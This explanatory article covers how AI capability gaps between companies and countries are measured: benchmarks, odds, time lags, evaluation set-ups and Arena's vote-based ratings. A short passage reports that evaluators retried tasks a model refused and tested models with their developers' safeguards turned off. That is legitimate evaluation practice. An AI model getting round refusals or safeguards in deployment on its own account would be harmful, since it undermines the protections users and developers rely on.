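# Measuring Capability Gaps Between AI Developers and Between Countries

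## What a capability gap is and the units it comes in

A capability gap is the difference between what the best AI models in one group can do and what the best in another can do. The groups may be the models of two companies or two countries, or the models that anyone can download and those that only their developers run. Government institutes, research organisations and the operators of public rankings estimate these gaps, mostly for large language models. They report them in different units that cannot be converted into one another without further assumptions, which causes much of the public disagreement about who is ahead.

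The estimates of the US lead over China that came out between April and July 2026 are a case in point. In April Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, put the top US model 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". On 1 May CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models for the US government, put China about eight months behind. In July the UK's AI Security Institute published an estimate of four to seven months, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

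Each number is correct by its own method. Stanford HAI compared ratings derived from users' votes. CAISI fitted one scale to the results of 35 models on 16 tests. AISI tested only skill at cyberattacks, and it compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which users reach only through the developer's service. It did not set out to compare countries, but the open-weight models happened to be Chinese and the closed ones American, so the broadcaster NDTV reported the result as China catching up with America.

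"Lead" can mean any of four quantities. A points gap is the difference between two scores on one scale at one date. Odds describe how likely the leader's model is to solve a task or win a comparison. A time lag is how many months earlier the leading group reached the trailing group's current level. A ratio of resources compares what goes into the models, such as money or chips, and does not measure capability. For example, Business Today, reporting on the Stanford index, put US private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion, more than 20 times China's disclosed figure, but cautioned that the Chinese figure probably leaves out much state-backed spending.

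### Benchmarks and frontiers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is usually the percentage of tasks solved. CAISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro on the same benchmarks. On PUMaC 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, both scored 96%. On PortBench, where the model must rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%. So the gap between the two models is zero or 34 percentage points, depending on the test. The mathematics problems have become too easy to show a difference between them, which evaluators call saturation. This is one reason evaluators combine many benchmarks into a single scale, such as the widely used Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI.

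Comparisons between countries or companies usually concern capability frontiers rather than single models. A group's frontier is the best score any of its models has reached so far. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, adds the useful condition that the model must be publicly or commercially available on the date in question.

A frontier defined this way never falls, and it rises in steps, each time a new model beats the record. In the ECI scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, GPT-5 took the US frontier to 150 in August 2025. GPT-5.1, released on 13 November, scored 149.7 and left the frontier unchanged. Five days later Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to about 153.5, and the following week Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 and did not raise it further. The US–China points gap therefore widened by more than three points between 17 and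 18 November, though China's frontier had not moved.

### Odds, the logistic function and confidence intervals

Percentages are a poor measure of capability because they are bounded at 0 and 100. A model that improves from 50% to 60% eliminates one in five of its failures, while one that improves from 89% to 99% eliminates ten in eleven. Odds reflect this difference better. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 75% chance means odds of 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. Improving from 50% to 60% raises the odds from 1 to 1.5, while improving from 89% to 99% raises them from about 8 to 99.

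The logistic function connects odds to a scale without a floor or ceiling. It turns any number x into a probability:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

σ(0) is 50%, σ(2) is 88% and σ(−2) is 12%. In σ(x), x is the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 to x multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. In CAISI's statistical model, an AI model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), the work behind the ECI, uses the same S-shaped curve for a model's score on a whole benchmark.

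CAISI stretches its scale so that 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. It rated GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. What that does to the success rate depends on the task:

| DeepSeek V4 Pro solves the task | Odds | Odds × 12.5 | GPT-5.5 should solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0.11 | 1.4 | 58% of the time |
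| 50% of the time | 1 | 12.5 | 93% of the time |
| 90% of the time | 9 | 112.5 | 99% of the time |

The same gap in points can therefore correspond to a difference of 48, 43 or 9 percentage points. The calculation assumes that the multiplier is the same for every task, which is only roughly true. If the PUMaC problems were all equally hard, DeepSeek's 96% would imply more than 99% for GPT-5.5, but CAISI measured 96%.

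In rankings built from votes, the odds refer to winning a vote. On Arena, the public site from which Stanford HAI took its ratings, users see two anonymous answers and pick the one they prefer. A model can win these votes more often without solving more tasks.

Every score also has sampling error, because a benchmark contains a limited number of tasks. Evaluators express this error with a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions, would cover the true value 95% of the time. If a model solves 80 of 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, and the interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 72% to 88%. A rival that solved 85 would not be clearly better. CAISI's intervals extend 28 points either side of each rating, so sampling error cannot plausibly explain a difference of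 460 points. However, the intervals do not account for a badly chosen set of benchmarks.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Whether "2.7% ahead" means anything depends on the kind of scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the standard classification in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which sorts scales by what one can do to the numbers without losing information.

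An ordinal scale, such as the one for mineral hardness, gives only an order. Rankings of AI companies are ordinal. In March 2026 the top four companies on Arena were Anthropic (1,503), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481). Neighboring companies are one rank apart, but the gaps between their scores are 8, 1 and 13 points.

On an interval scale, differences are meaningful but the zero is a convention. Stevens's example is temperature, where 20°C looks like twice 10°C but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Capability scores work the same way. Ho and colleagues set their zero at the difficulty of one particular benchmark, and GPT-5's score of 2.65 is 66% higher than GPT-4's 1.60. On the ECI, which rescales the same method and updates the data, Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at about 150 and GPT-4 at about 126, a difference of 19%. Both percentages depend on where the zero was set,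 so neither measures how much more capable GPT-5 is. Comparisons of differences carry over between the two scales, at least approximately. OpenAI's o3 is 87% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the first and 89% on the second. Arena points also have an arbitrary zero, so the 2.7% would change if the site added a constant to every rating.

A ratio scale has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense on it. Dollars, chips and lengths of time are all measured on ratio scales. A lag of eight months is twice a lag of four, whether it is measured in months or weeks. Stevens noted that calendar dates form an interval scale while periods between dates form a ratio scale, and the same is true of models' release dates and the time lags between them. Statisticians have long disputed how strictly to apply Stevens's typology, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies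 Are Misleading*, complain that its users ignore the old criticisms. Regardless of that dispute, ratios between values on a scale with an arbitrary zero depend on where the zero is placed.

### Vertical and horizontal distance

On a chart with time along the bottom and capability points up the side, the leader's and follower's lines both rise from left to right, with the leader's above. The vertical distance between them at any date is the points gap. The time lag is the horizontal distance, in months, from the follower's latest point back to the leader's line.

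Suppose both lines have been rising by 1 point a month and the follower is 8 points lower, so the lag is 8 months. At month 0, the leader's line steepens to 2.5 points a month and the follower's to 2.3.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Points gap | Time lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 92 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 112.5 | 103.5 | 9 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 125 | 115 | 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 150 | 138 | 12 | 4.8 |

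In ten months the points gap has grown by a quarter and the lag has halved, so the same data could be used to report that the leader is pulling away or that the follower is catching up. Once the follower has reached the steep part of the leader's line, the lag is the points gap divided by the leader's speed, which here is 10 points / 2.5 points per month = 4 months. In the table, the lag falls only once, then slowly rises again because the leader is still slightly faster.

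Economists faced this problem long before AI. Sicherl (1987), in *A New Measure of Disparities in Development*, expressed the gap between men's and women's wages as both a percentage and a length of time. In 1976 men's average wage was 37% higher than women's, and men had already earned the women's 1976 wage in 1969, seven years earlier. Sicherl showed that for a quantity that grows by a steady percentage, the time distance is the logarithm of the ratio divided by the growth rate. A 37% gap is therefore seven years at 4.5% annual growth and almost sixteen at 2%. The formula needs a true zero, which wages have but capability scores lack, so for capability scores one divides the difference in points by points per month, as above.

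Sicherl also separated two time distances that are easy to confuse. The backward distance is the time since the leader passed the follower's present level, and the forward distance is the time until the follower reaches the leader's present level. At month 0 in the table, the backward distance is 8 months, but the follower will reach 100 points after only 8 / 2.3, or about 3.5 months. Published lags for AI models are nearly all backward distances. They equal the forward distance only if the follower climbs from its present level to the leader's as fast as the leader did.

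AISI found that the lag of open-weight models on cyber tasks had narrowed from a range of six to ten months in 2025, during a period of rapid progress at the frontier. The open-weight models therefore kept up with faster progress, but the gap in capability did not necessarily shrink, because the frontier now advances further each month.

### Who needs the figure

The US government restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and officials want to know whether the restrictions work. The restrictions directly limit China's computing power, so the first place to look for an effect is the ratio of the two countries' computing power. But the restrictions are meant to delay China, and only a time lag measures delay. An analysis of DeepSeek V4 from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, measured the gap in months and found no evidence that Chinese firms were closing it. However,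 a lag can shorten merely because progress has sped up everywhere, so a shorter lag is weak evidence that the restrictions have failed.

For people who defend computer networks, who can access a model matters more than which country it comes from. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, because defenders can use the best closed systems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Defenders need to know the forward distance, which is the time until an open-weight model matches today's best closed models. AISI measured the backward distance, which is how long ago closed models had the abilities that open-weight models have now. It warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

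Forecasters do better to start with a gap measured in points. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier on their scale had risen by about 0.55 points a year, in a nearly straight line that is easy to extend. A forecaster who starts with a gap in months has already assumed a rate of progress.

A company choosing a model can buy the leader's today, so it has little use for these measures. It needs to know how often each model succeeds at the company's own tasks and how much each success costs. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar capability, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released four months later.

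## Deciding which models to compare, on which dates and under which conditions

Before calculating a gap, an evaluator has to decide which models to count, the date from which each one counts, which country to assign it to, and how to run it. These decisions can change the result more than the statistical analysis that follows. For example, the software around the model determined whether Anthropic or OpenAI led ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI agents play unfamiliar puzzle games, in December 2026.

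### Public, restricted and unreleased models

Anyone can use a public model, selected customers can use a restricted one, and only the developer's own staff can use an unreleased one. Most comparisons include only public models because outsiders can test them and repeat each other's tests. CAISI's chart for DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, covered only public models.

Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also gave results for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a browser flaw into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%. The US lead on this test was 36 percentage points with the restricted model and 19 without it. On CAISI's other cyber benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview, so including the restricted model did not change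 the US lead.

Restricted models can also top general rankings. On 28 October 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, while only selected users had access. It scored nine points above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, so a ranking limited to models that anyone can use would have given Google a lower score that day. It makes sense to include restricted models when measuring what a developer can build, but they should be left out until general release when measuring what an ordinary customer or attacker can use. The distinction hardly matters when wider access follows within days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model went first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying subscribers over the following days.

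Unreleased models are harder to include because outsiders seldom have scores for them. Epoch AI lists one Google DeepMind system, AI co-mathematician, as "Unreleased" and gives it no ECI score. Epoch AI also warns that leading closed labs sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its estimate of the gap between open and closed models may be too small. Public comparisons measure the lead in released models, which can differ from the lead in all the models companies have built.

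A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the follower builds each level of capability *g* months after the leader. The leader then waits *a* months before releasing a model and the follower waits *b* months. The public sees the leader's model at month *a* and the follower's equivalent at month *g + b*, so

public lag = g + b − a

If the follower is really 8 months behind, but the leader waits 4 months to release its model and the follower waits 1, the lag between public releases is 5 months. Equal delays cancel out. If the leader's delay grows from 1 month to 4 and the follower's stays the same, the public lag shrinks by 3 months even though the follower is no closer. This bias probably makes the US lead look smaller than it is, though outsiders do not know how long Chinese companies hold back their own models.

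### Announcement and release dates

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores about one ECI point above o3 and came out on 27 January 2026. The gap between the two models is therefore thirteen months counting from o3's announcement, or nine counting from its release.

The announcement date is closer to when the capability first existed, which suits a study of research progress. But the developer chooses what to show at an announcement, nobody else can check it, and the version that customers get may be different. Epoch AI's score for o3 is for the version dated 16 April 2025, so assigning it to the December 2024 announcement assumes that the model did not change in between.

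Developers also update models without changing their names. Epoch AI lists three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, from April, June and September 2025, with scores of 140.7, 140.4 and 143.4. It gives all three the same publication date, 17 April. An analyst who used that date for the September version would place almost three points of progress five months too early. The release date of the exact version tested is a safer default, and it has to be used for both the leader and the follower. Using announcement dates for the leader and release dates for the follower would lengthen every measured lag.

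For open-weight models, the relevant date is the day people can download the weights. Moonshot had announced that it would release Kimi K3's weights at the end of July 2026, and AISI planned to test the model only after they came out.

### Assigning a model to a country

Epoch AI assigns each model to the country of the organisation that made it. That is easy for DeepSeek or OpenAI, but harder when a model's developers have ties to more than one country. Epoch AI lists BLOOM, a 2022 open-weight model from Hugging Face and the research collaboration BigScience, under both France and the United States. Google DeepMind has its head office in London and an American parent company, and Epoch AI counts it as American. If Epoch AI counted it as British, the United Kingdom would have taken the lead on the ECI on 18 November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro came out.

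A model built on another country's model is also hard to assign to one country. The British company Stability AI made Stable Beluga 2 by further training Llama 2 70B, a model from the American company Meta. Epoch AI lists Stable Beluga 2 as British and rates it about three points above the original, although most of the work behind its score was American.

The software around a model can come from a different developer than the model itself. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a puzzle-solving system that runs a modified version of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on OpenAI's Codex agent software. The system's score is weak evidence of how well China or the United States could build such a system alone.

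Assigning models to countries by the developer's head office is reasonable for the US–China comparison because the leading developers are clearly American or Chinese. For a study of export controls, it is more relevant who trained the underlying model and on whose chips. The choice of rule can determine the result of comparisons among European countries, so the gap is worth calculating under more than one rule.

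### One flagship or the best of all models

An evaluator can compare developers by their main models or by the best score among all the models each has released. In March 2026 this choice determined whether Google or OpenAI led the ECI. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 156.1 but behind GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.7, so OpenAI led only if the Pro version counted. Both differences are well within the uncertainty of the scores.

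Taking the best score among all of a developer's models fits the definition of a capability frontier and avoids arguments about which product is the flagship. However, it favours developers with many models, because each model is another chance of a lucky score. Suppose every score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a developer has five equally capable models, its best score will be about 2.3 points too high on average, while the score of a developer with one model will be right on average. Testing the top-scoring model again on fresh tasks removes most of this advantage.

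Testing every model is expensive, so evaluators often test only the likely leaders. AISI published results for two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it considered possible leaders among open-weight models in cyber skills. If an evaluator overlooks the actual open-weight leader, the measured gap will be too large.

### Reasoning effort, token budgets and refusals

Elicitation means the prompts, tools, reasoning effort and token budget that an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. A token is a word or part of a word. Reasoning effort controls how much intermediate text a model produces before it answers.

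Changing only the effort setting can erase a model's lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, noted that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index at its "max" setting but tied with its rivals at "xhigh". Evaluators may not have time to test every setting. ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, ran Claude Opus 5 on the benchmark's games only at high effort because the testing window was short (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). The model's score of 30% was a record at the time but may still have understated its capability.

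More reasoning effort does not always improve scores, though. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 35% on the standard set-up with reasoning switched off, 17.5% at low effort and 63% at maximum. An evaluator who tested only the low setting would have recorded less than a third of the model's best score. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 a single ECI score for all its settings, so the ECI does not show how that model's performance varies with effort.

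A token budget limits how long a model may work on a task. CAISI allowed 500,000 "weighted tokens" per task on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and a million on PortBench. Each token the model writes counts in full, each new input token counts for 23%, and every input token, new or repeated, counts for a further 2%. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 300,000 new ones, and the software resends the growing conversation until total input reaches 10 million. The agent has used 200,000 + 69,000 + 200,000 = 469,000 weighted tokens, close to the SWE-Bench limit. CAISI noted that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, agent software and budget.

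The same number of tokens can cost very different amounts on different models. AISI paid about $85 for a 100-million-token run of Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated that the same run would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of the Claude run, an attacker could give DeepSeek about 71 times as many tokens. Whether the extra tokens would help depends on the task. When AISI raised the limit on its shorter cyber tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models as before.

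Refusals can make a capable model look weak. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, and AISI got around this by retrying a few times. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the system-level safeguards that developers place around them. It left in place the refusals that both American and Chinese models learn in training. Removing the safeguards makes sense for measuring capability, but the public cannot use the American models without them. On tasks that the safeguards block, the gap in what ordinary users can do is therefore smaller than the gap CAISI measured.

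### Who runs an open-weight model

An evaluator can run an open-weight model on its own machines or use it through a hosting company, and the same weights may perform differently depending on where they run. Epoch AI lists separate runs of Kimi K2.5, including one hosted by Fireworks, but gives them a single ECI score.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. It used a quantised version, which saves memory by storing each of the model's parameters less precisely, in 8 bits instead of 16. CAISI chose this version because Z.ai appears to serve it to users. To check for mistakes, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and AIME 2026, a mathematics test.

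That check would expose a badly configured server, but it could miss small losses in accuracy, since the standard error on GPQA-Diamond was 2 percentage points. A model that passes on short questions may still not run properly on agent tasks with hundreds of steps.

The wording of the prompt also affected scores. For the mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. On the PUMaC problems, GLM-5.2 scored 95.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 96.4%. If only GLM-5.2's score had dropped by 5–10%, the gap would have grown from 0.9 points to roughly six to eleven.

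Errors of this kind mostly make open-weight models look worse, because a faulty set-up is much more likely to lower a score than raise it. AISI said its tests "likely slightly" underestimated what open-weight models can do at their best, since it had not tried to optimise its set-up for them. Its estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap may therefore be a little too high, at least as a measure of what a skilled attacker could get from these models.

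### How the set-up decides who leads ARC-AGI-3

The set-up matters most on ARC-AGI-3. The agent receives no instructions and has to discover each game's rules and goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means it completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

ARC Prize runs models in two harnesses, which are the programs that pass information between a model and a game. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that the model's own developer provides. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported these scores in December:

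| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

On the standard harness, Anthropic leads OpenAI by 11 points. Reports in November put Fable 5.2 at 79%, which also puts Anthropic ahead. OpenAI's best score is 19 points higher than Anthropic's only score, but the two come from different tests. With an adapted harness, Fable 5.2 could at most tie Astra, since the maximum score is 100%. The gap between OpenAI and Google shrinks from 20.5 points to 2.5 with adapted harnesses, partly because both models are close to that maximum.

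OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues for the adapted harness. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and summarise long conversations, and its products work that way. With both features on, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and wrote a sixth as many tokens.

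ARC Prize argues that only the standard harness treats all companies alike, and that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with it. It now publishes scores from both standard and adapted harnesses. OpenAI is right that the standard harness understates what its customers can do. But an adapted score also reflects the developer's engineering around the model, so it measures products better than models. Either kind of harness can support a fair comparison if every model uses the same kind.

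Comparing scores from different harnesses also exaggerates progress over time. GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish. GPT-6 Astra then scored 99.9% with the adapted harness, the figure OpenAI used in its launch announcement. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness. The improvement from Sol to Astra was 55 points on the same harness, compared with 92 points when the harnesses differ. With the adapted harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off.

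Outside teams have raised scores further with custom harnesses. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games; with this harness and the same weights, it scored 95%. For games that scored below 80, the team reran the model at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. This raised the total somewhat but cannot account for most of the 82-point difference.

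Frieder's system, which used one of Alibaba's Qwen models compressed to run on a single graphics card, scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard of an ARC-AGI-3 competition. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, but on a different leaderboard and with a different harness, so the scores do not show that Alibaba has overtaken OpenAI. Frieder's agent could keep files of confirmed rules and reusable scripts, which the standard harness does not allow.

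### A checklist

An evaluator should settle the following points before seeing any results and publish them with the measured gap. The same applies to the choice of benchmarks. CAISI fixed its tests in advance and put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, while results on the tests DeepSeek selected implied a gap of about two months.

- Does the comparison include restricted models, and on both sides?
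- Does each date refer to the release of the exact version tested or, for open-weight models, to the day the weights became available?
- What decides a model's country, and would another reasonable rule change the leader?
- Is the comparison between flagships or between the best of all models, and how many models did each side have?
- Did all models use the same kind of harness, with comparable effort settings and budgets?
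- Which safeguards were off, and how did the evaluator treat refusals?
- Who hosted the open-weight models, at what precision, and which published results did the evaluator reproduce?

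## Building a rating from head-to-head votes

The 2.7% US lead in Stanford HAI's index came from Arena ratings, which a statistical model calculates from many thousands of votes. These ratings have a margin of error and depend on which other AI models were included and on choices such as how to count a tie.

### How Arena collects and filters votes

Arena opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research organisation LMSYS. It later became a company called LMArena, now Arena. Visitors write their own prompts. In the original design, described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), they see two anonymous answers and vote for one of them, "tie" or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names are revealed count.

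Since 12 May 2026, the ratings have also drawn on ordinary chats. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that 10% of one-to-one chat sessions are turned into battles between two random models. These battles have longer, harder prompts and involve more coding. Arena ignores a battle if the user skips the vote, so the user has picked a winner in every battle it counts from this source.

Arena discards some votes before calculating ratings. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a limit on the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. It also describes a filter for conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its identity, which make up less than 4%. Since September 2025, another filter has removed users whose voting patterns look arbitrary. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to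 be listed. If those votes date from anonymous testing before release, Arena marks the score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to judge a sample of battles again and check the facts. Ordinary voters agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the expert and the pair of models. The experts agreed with each other 79% of the time on one pair of models and 90% on the other, so taste probably explains much of the disagreement.

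Arena's *Product Changelog* records that since July 2026 the site has also ranked models with AI judges trained on past votes, so some of its newer rankings are based on votes only indirectly.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out the underlying method in 1929 to rate players in chess tournaments. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952, in *Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs*, and it now carries their names. Each competitor has one rating, and the chance of winning depends only on the difference d between two ratings:

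P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

This is the logistic function on the Elo scale, where 400 points mean tenfold odds. With equal ratings the chance is 50%, and with a lead of 100 points it is 64%. Turned round, the formula gives the rating difference from the odds of winning:

d = 400 × log₁₀(odds)

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 60 of 100. The odds are 60/40 = 1.5 each time, which gives a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. A is therefore rated about 70 points above B and 141 above C. The odds that A beats C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or a 69% chance, even though nobody has compared them directly.

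Now suppose 100 people do compare A with C, and A wins only 60 of those votes too. No set of three ratings can reproduce all three results, because two steps of 70 points imply 69 wins. The usual solution is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the ratings under which the observed votes would have been most probable. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times model i beat model j, the fit maximises

Σ wᵢⱼ × log P(i beats j)

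over all pairs in both directions. At the maximum, every model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. In the example, the fit spreads the mismatch over all three pairs:

| Pair | Votes for the first model | Fitted gap | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 of 100 | 47 points | 57% |
| B and C | 60 of 100 | 47 points | 57% |
| A and C | 60 of 100 | 94 points | 63% |

A won 120 votes in all, and the predictions for its two pairs also add up to 120. The gap between A and B has fallen from 70 points to 47 although nobody cast another vote on that pair.

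Software can fit the Bradley-Terry model as a logistic regression with one coefficient per model. LMArena then multiplies the coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they look like chess ratings, a step that its *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls "purely cosmetic." The factor of 400 is right for coefficients in base-10 logarithms. Many statistics packages use natural logarithms, and their coefficients need a factor of 400/ln 10, or about 173.7. Mixing up the two factors makes every gap 2.3 times too large or too small.

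The model doesn't account for ties, so a leaderboard has to add a rule for them. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule Chatbot Arena used, which counts a win as two wins and a tie as one win and one loss. If A gets 45 votes, B gets 30 and 25 are ties, A has 115 of 200 counted wins, which makes a gap of 53 points. Leaving out the ties would give A 60% of the votes and a gap of 70 points, so two leaderboards with the same votes can report gaps that differ by about a third.

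### Elo's update and the order of games

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, published his system for the US Chess Federation in 1967. The version now used for AI models has the same formula for the chance of winning, but it adjusts the ratings after every game instead of fitting all the games together:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is the predicted chance of winning, and K sets how much each result can change a rating. With K = 32, a player who beats an equally rated opponent gains 16 points, and the opponent loses 16.

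This rule gives recent games the most weight, which suits chess players because their skill changes. A fixed version of a language model does not improve between votes, so the order of the votes should not affect its rating, but with Elo's update it does. In the example of 100 votes in which A beat B 60 times, both models start with equal ratings and K = 32. If A's 60 wins come before its 40 losses, A finishes about 400 points behind B. If the losses come first, A finishes almost 500 points ahead. The Bradley–Terry fit gives A a 70-point lead in either case. Votes never arrive in such an extreme order, but less extreme runs of wins or losses have the same effect on a smaller scale.

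In 2023, when several AI developers and leaderboards were using Elo ratings, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues tested in *Elo Uncovered* how much the ratings depend on the order of games. They simulated 1,000 games between two models, shuffled the results into as many as 10,000 different orders, and recalculated the ratings each time. The ratings were stable when one model won at least 60% of games. When the models were nearly equal, a single ordering often put the wrong one ahead, especially with a large K. In human votes on 400 prompts, ratings were also stable for two models that split the votes 64 to 36, but volatile for two that split them 51 to 49.

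Boubdir and colleagues recommended averaging ratings over at least 100 orderings of the votes. This reduces the noise from vote order but not from having few votes. With 1,000 votes, a true win rate of 51% is within one standard error of 50%, so no method could reliably identify the better model.

Arena reported Elo ratings at first. Chiang and colleagues replaced them with Bradley–Terry ratings, which the site still uses, because Bradley–Terry gives better statistical estimates. Elo ratings remain common in competitive programming, where they have similar problems. *When Elo Lies* (2026) tested language models on problems from the contest site Codeforces and found that the same model's rating could change drastically with the order of its submissions and the choice of contests.

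### How many votes it takes to measure a gap

The margin of error follows from the one for a percentage. If A wins a share p of n independent votes against B, the standard error of p is √(p(1−p)/n). The rating gap is 173.7 × ln(p/(1−p)), so near p a small change in the share moves the gap by 173.7/(p(1−p)) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

standard error of the gap = 173.7 / √(n × p(1−p))

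For two nearly equal models, p is about 0.5 and the standard error is about 347/√n points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 681/√n points, either way:

| Direct votes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | ± 68 points |
| 1,000 | ± 22 points |
| 10,000 | ± 7 points |
| 18,500 | ± 5 points |
| 464,000 | ± 1 point |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many votes. In the worked example, 100 votes give a 70-point gap with an interval of about 1 to 140 points, so A is only just distinguishable from B. Confirming a lead as small as xAI's one-point lead over Google in March 2026 would take more than 460,000 direct votes.

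Most votes on Arena are indirect evidence about any particular pair of models, since each model is compared with dozens of others. Suppose two models are never compared directly, but each has n votes against roughly equal opponents whose ratings are known precisely. The gap between the two models' ratings then includes the errors of both, so its standard error is √2 × 347/√n. An interval of ±5 points requires about 37,000 votes for each model.

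Choosing pairs selectively instead of at random saves few votes when the goal is to estimate ratings. Chiang and colleagues tested a rule that favours the pairs whose votes would reduce uncertainty most. To reach the same precision as this rule, random pairing needed 54% more votes to estimate each pair's win rate, but only 5% more to estimate the ratings.

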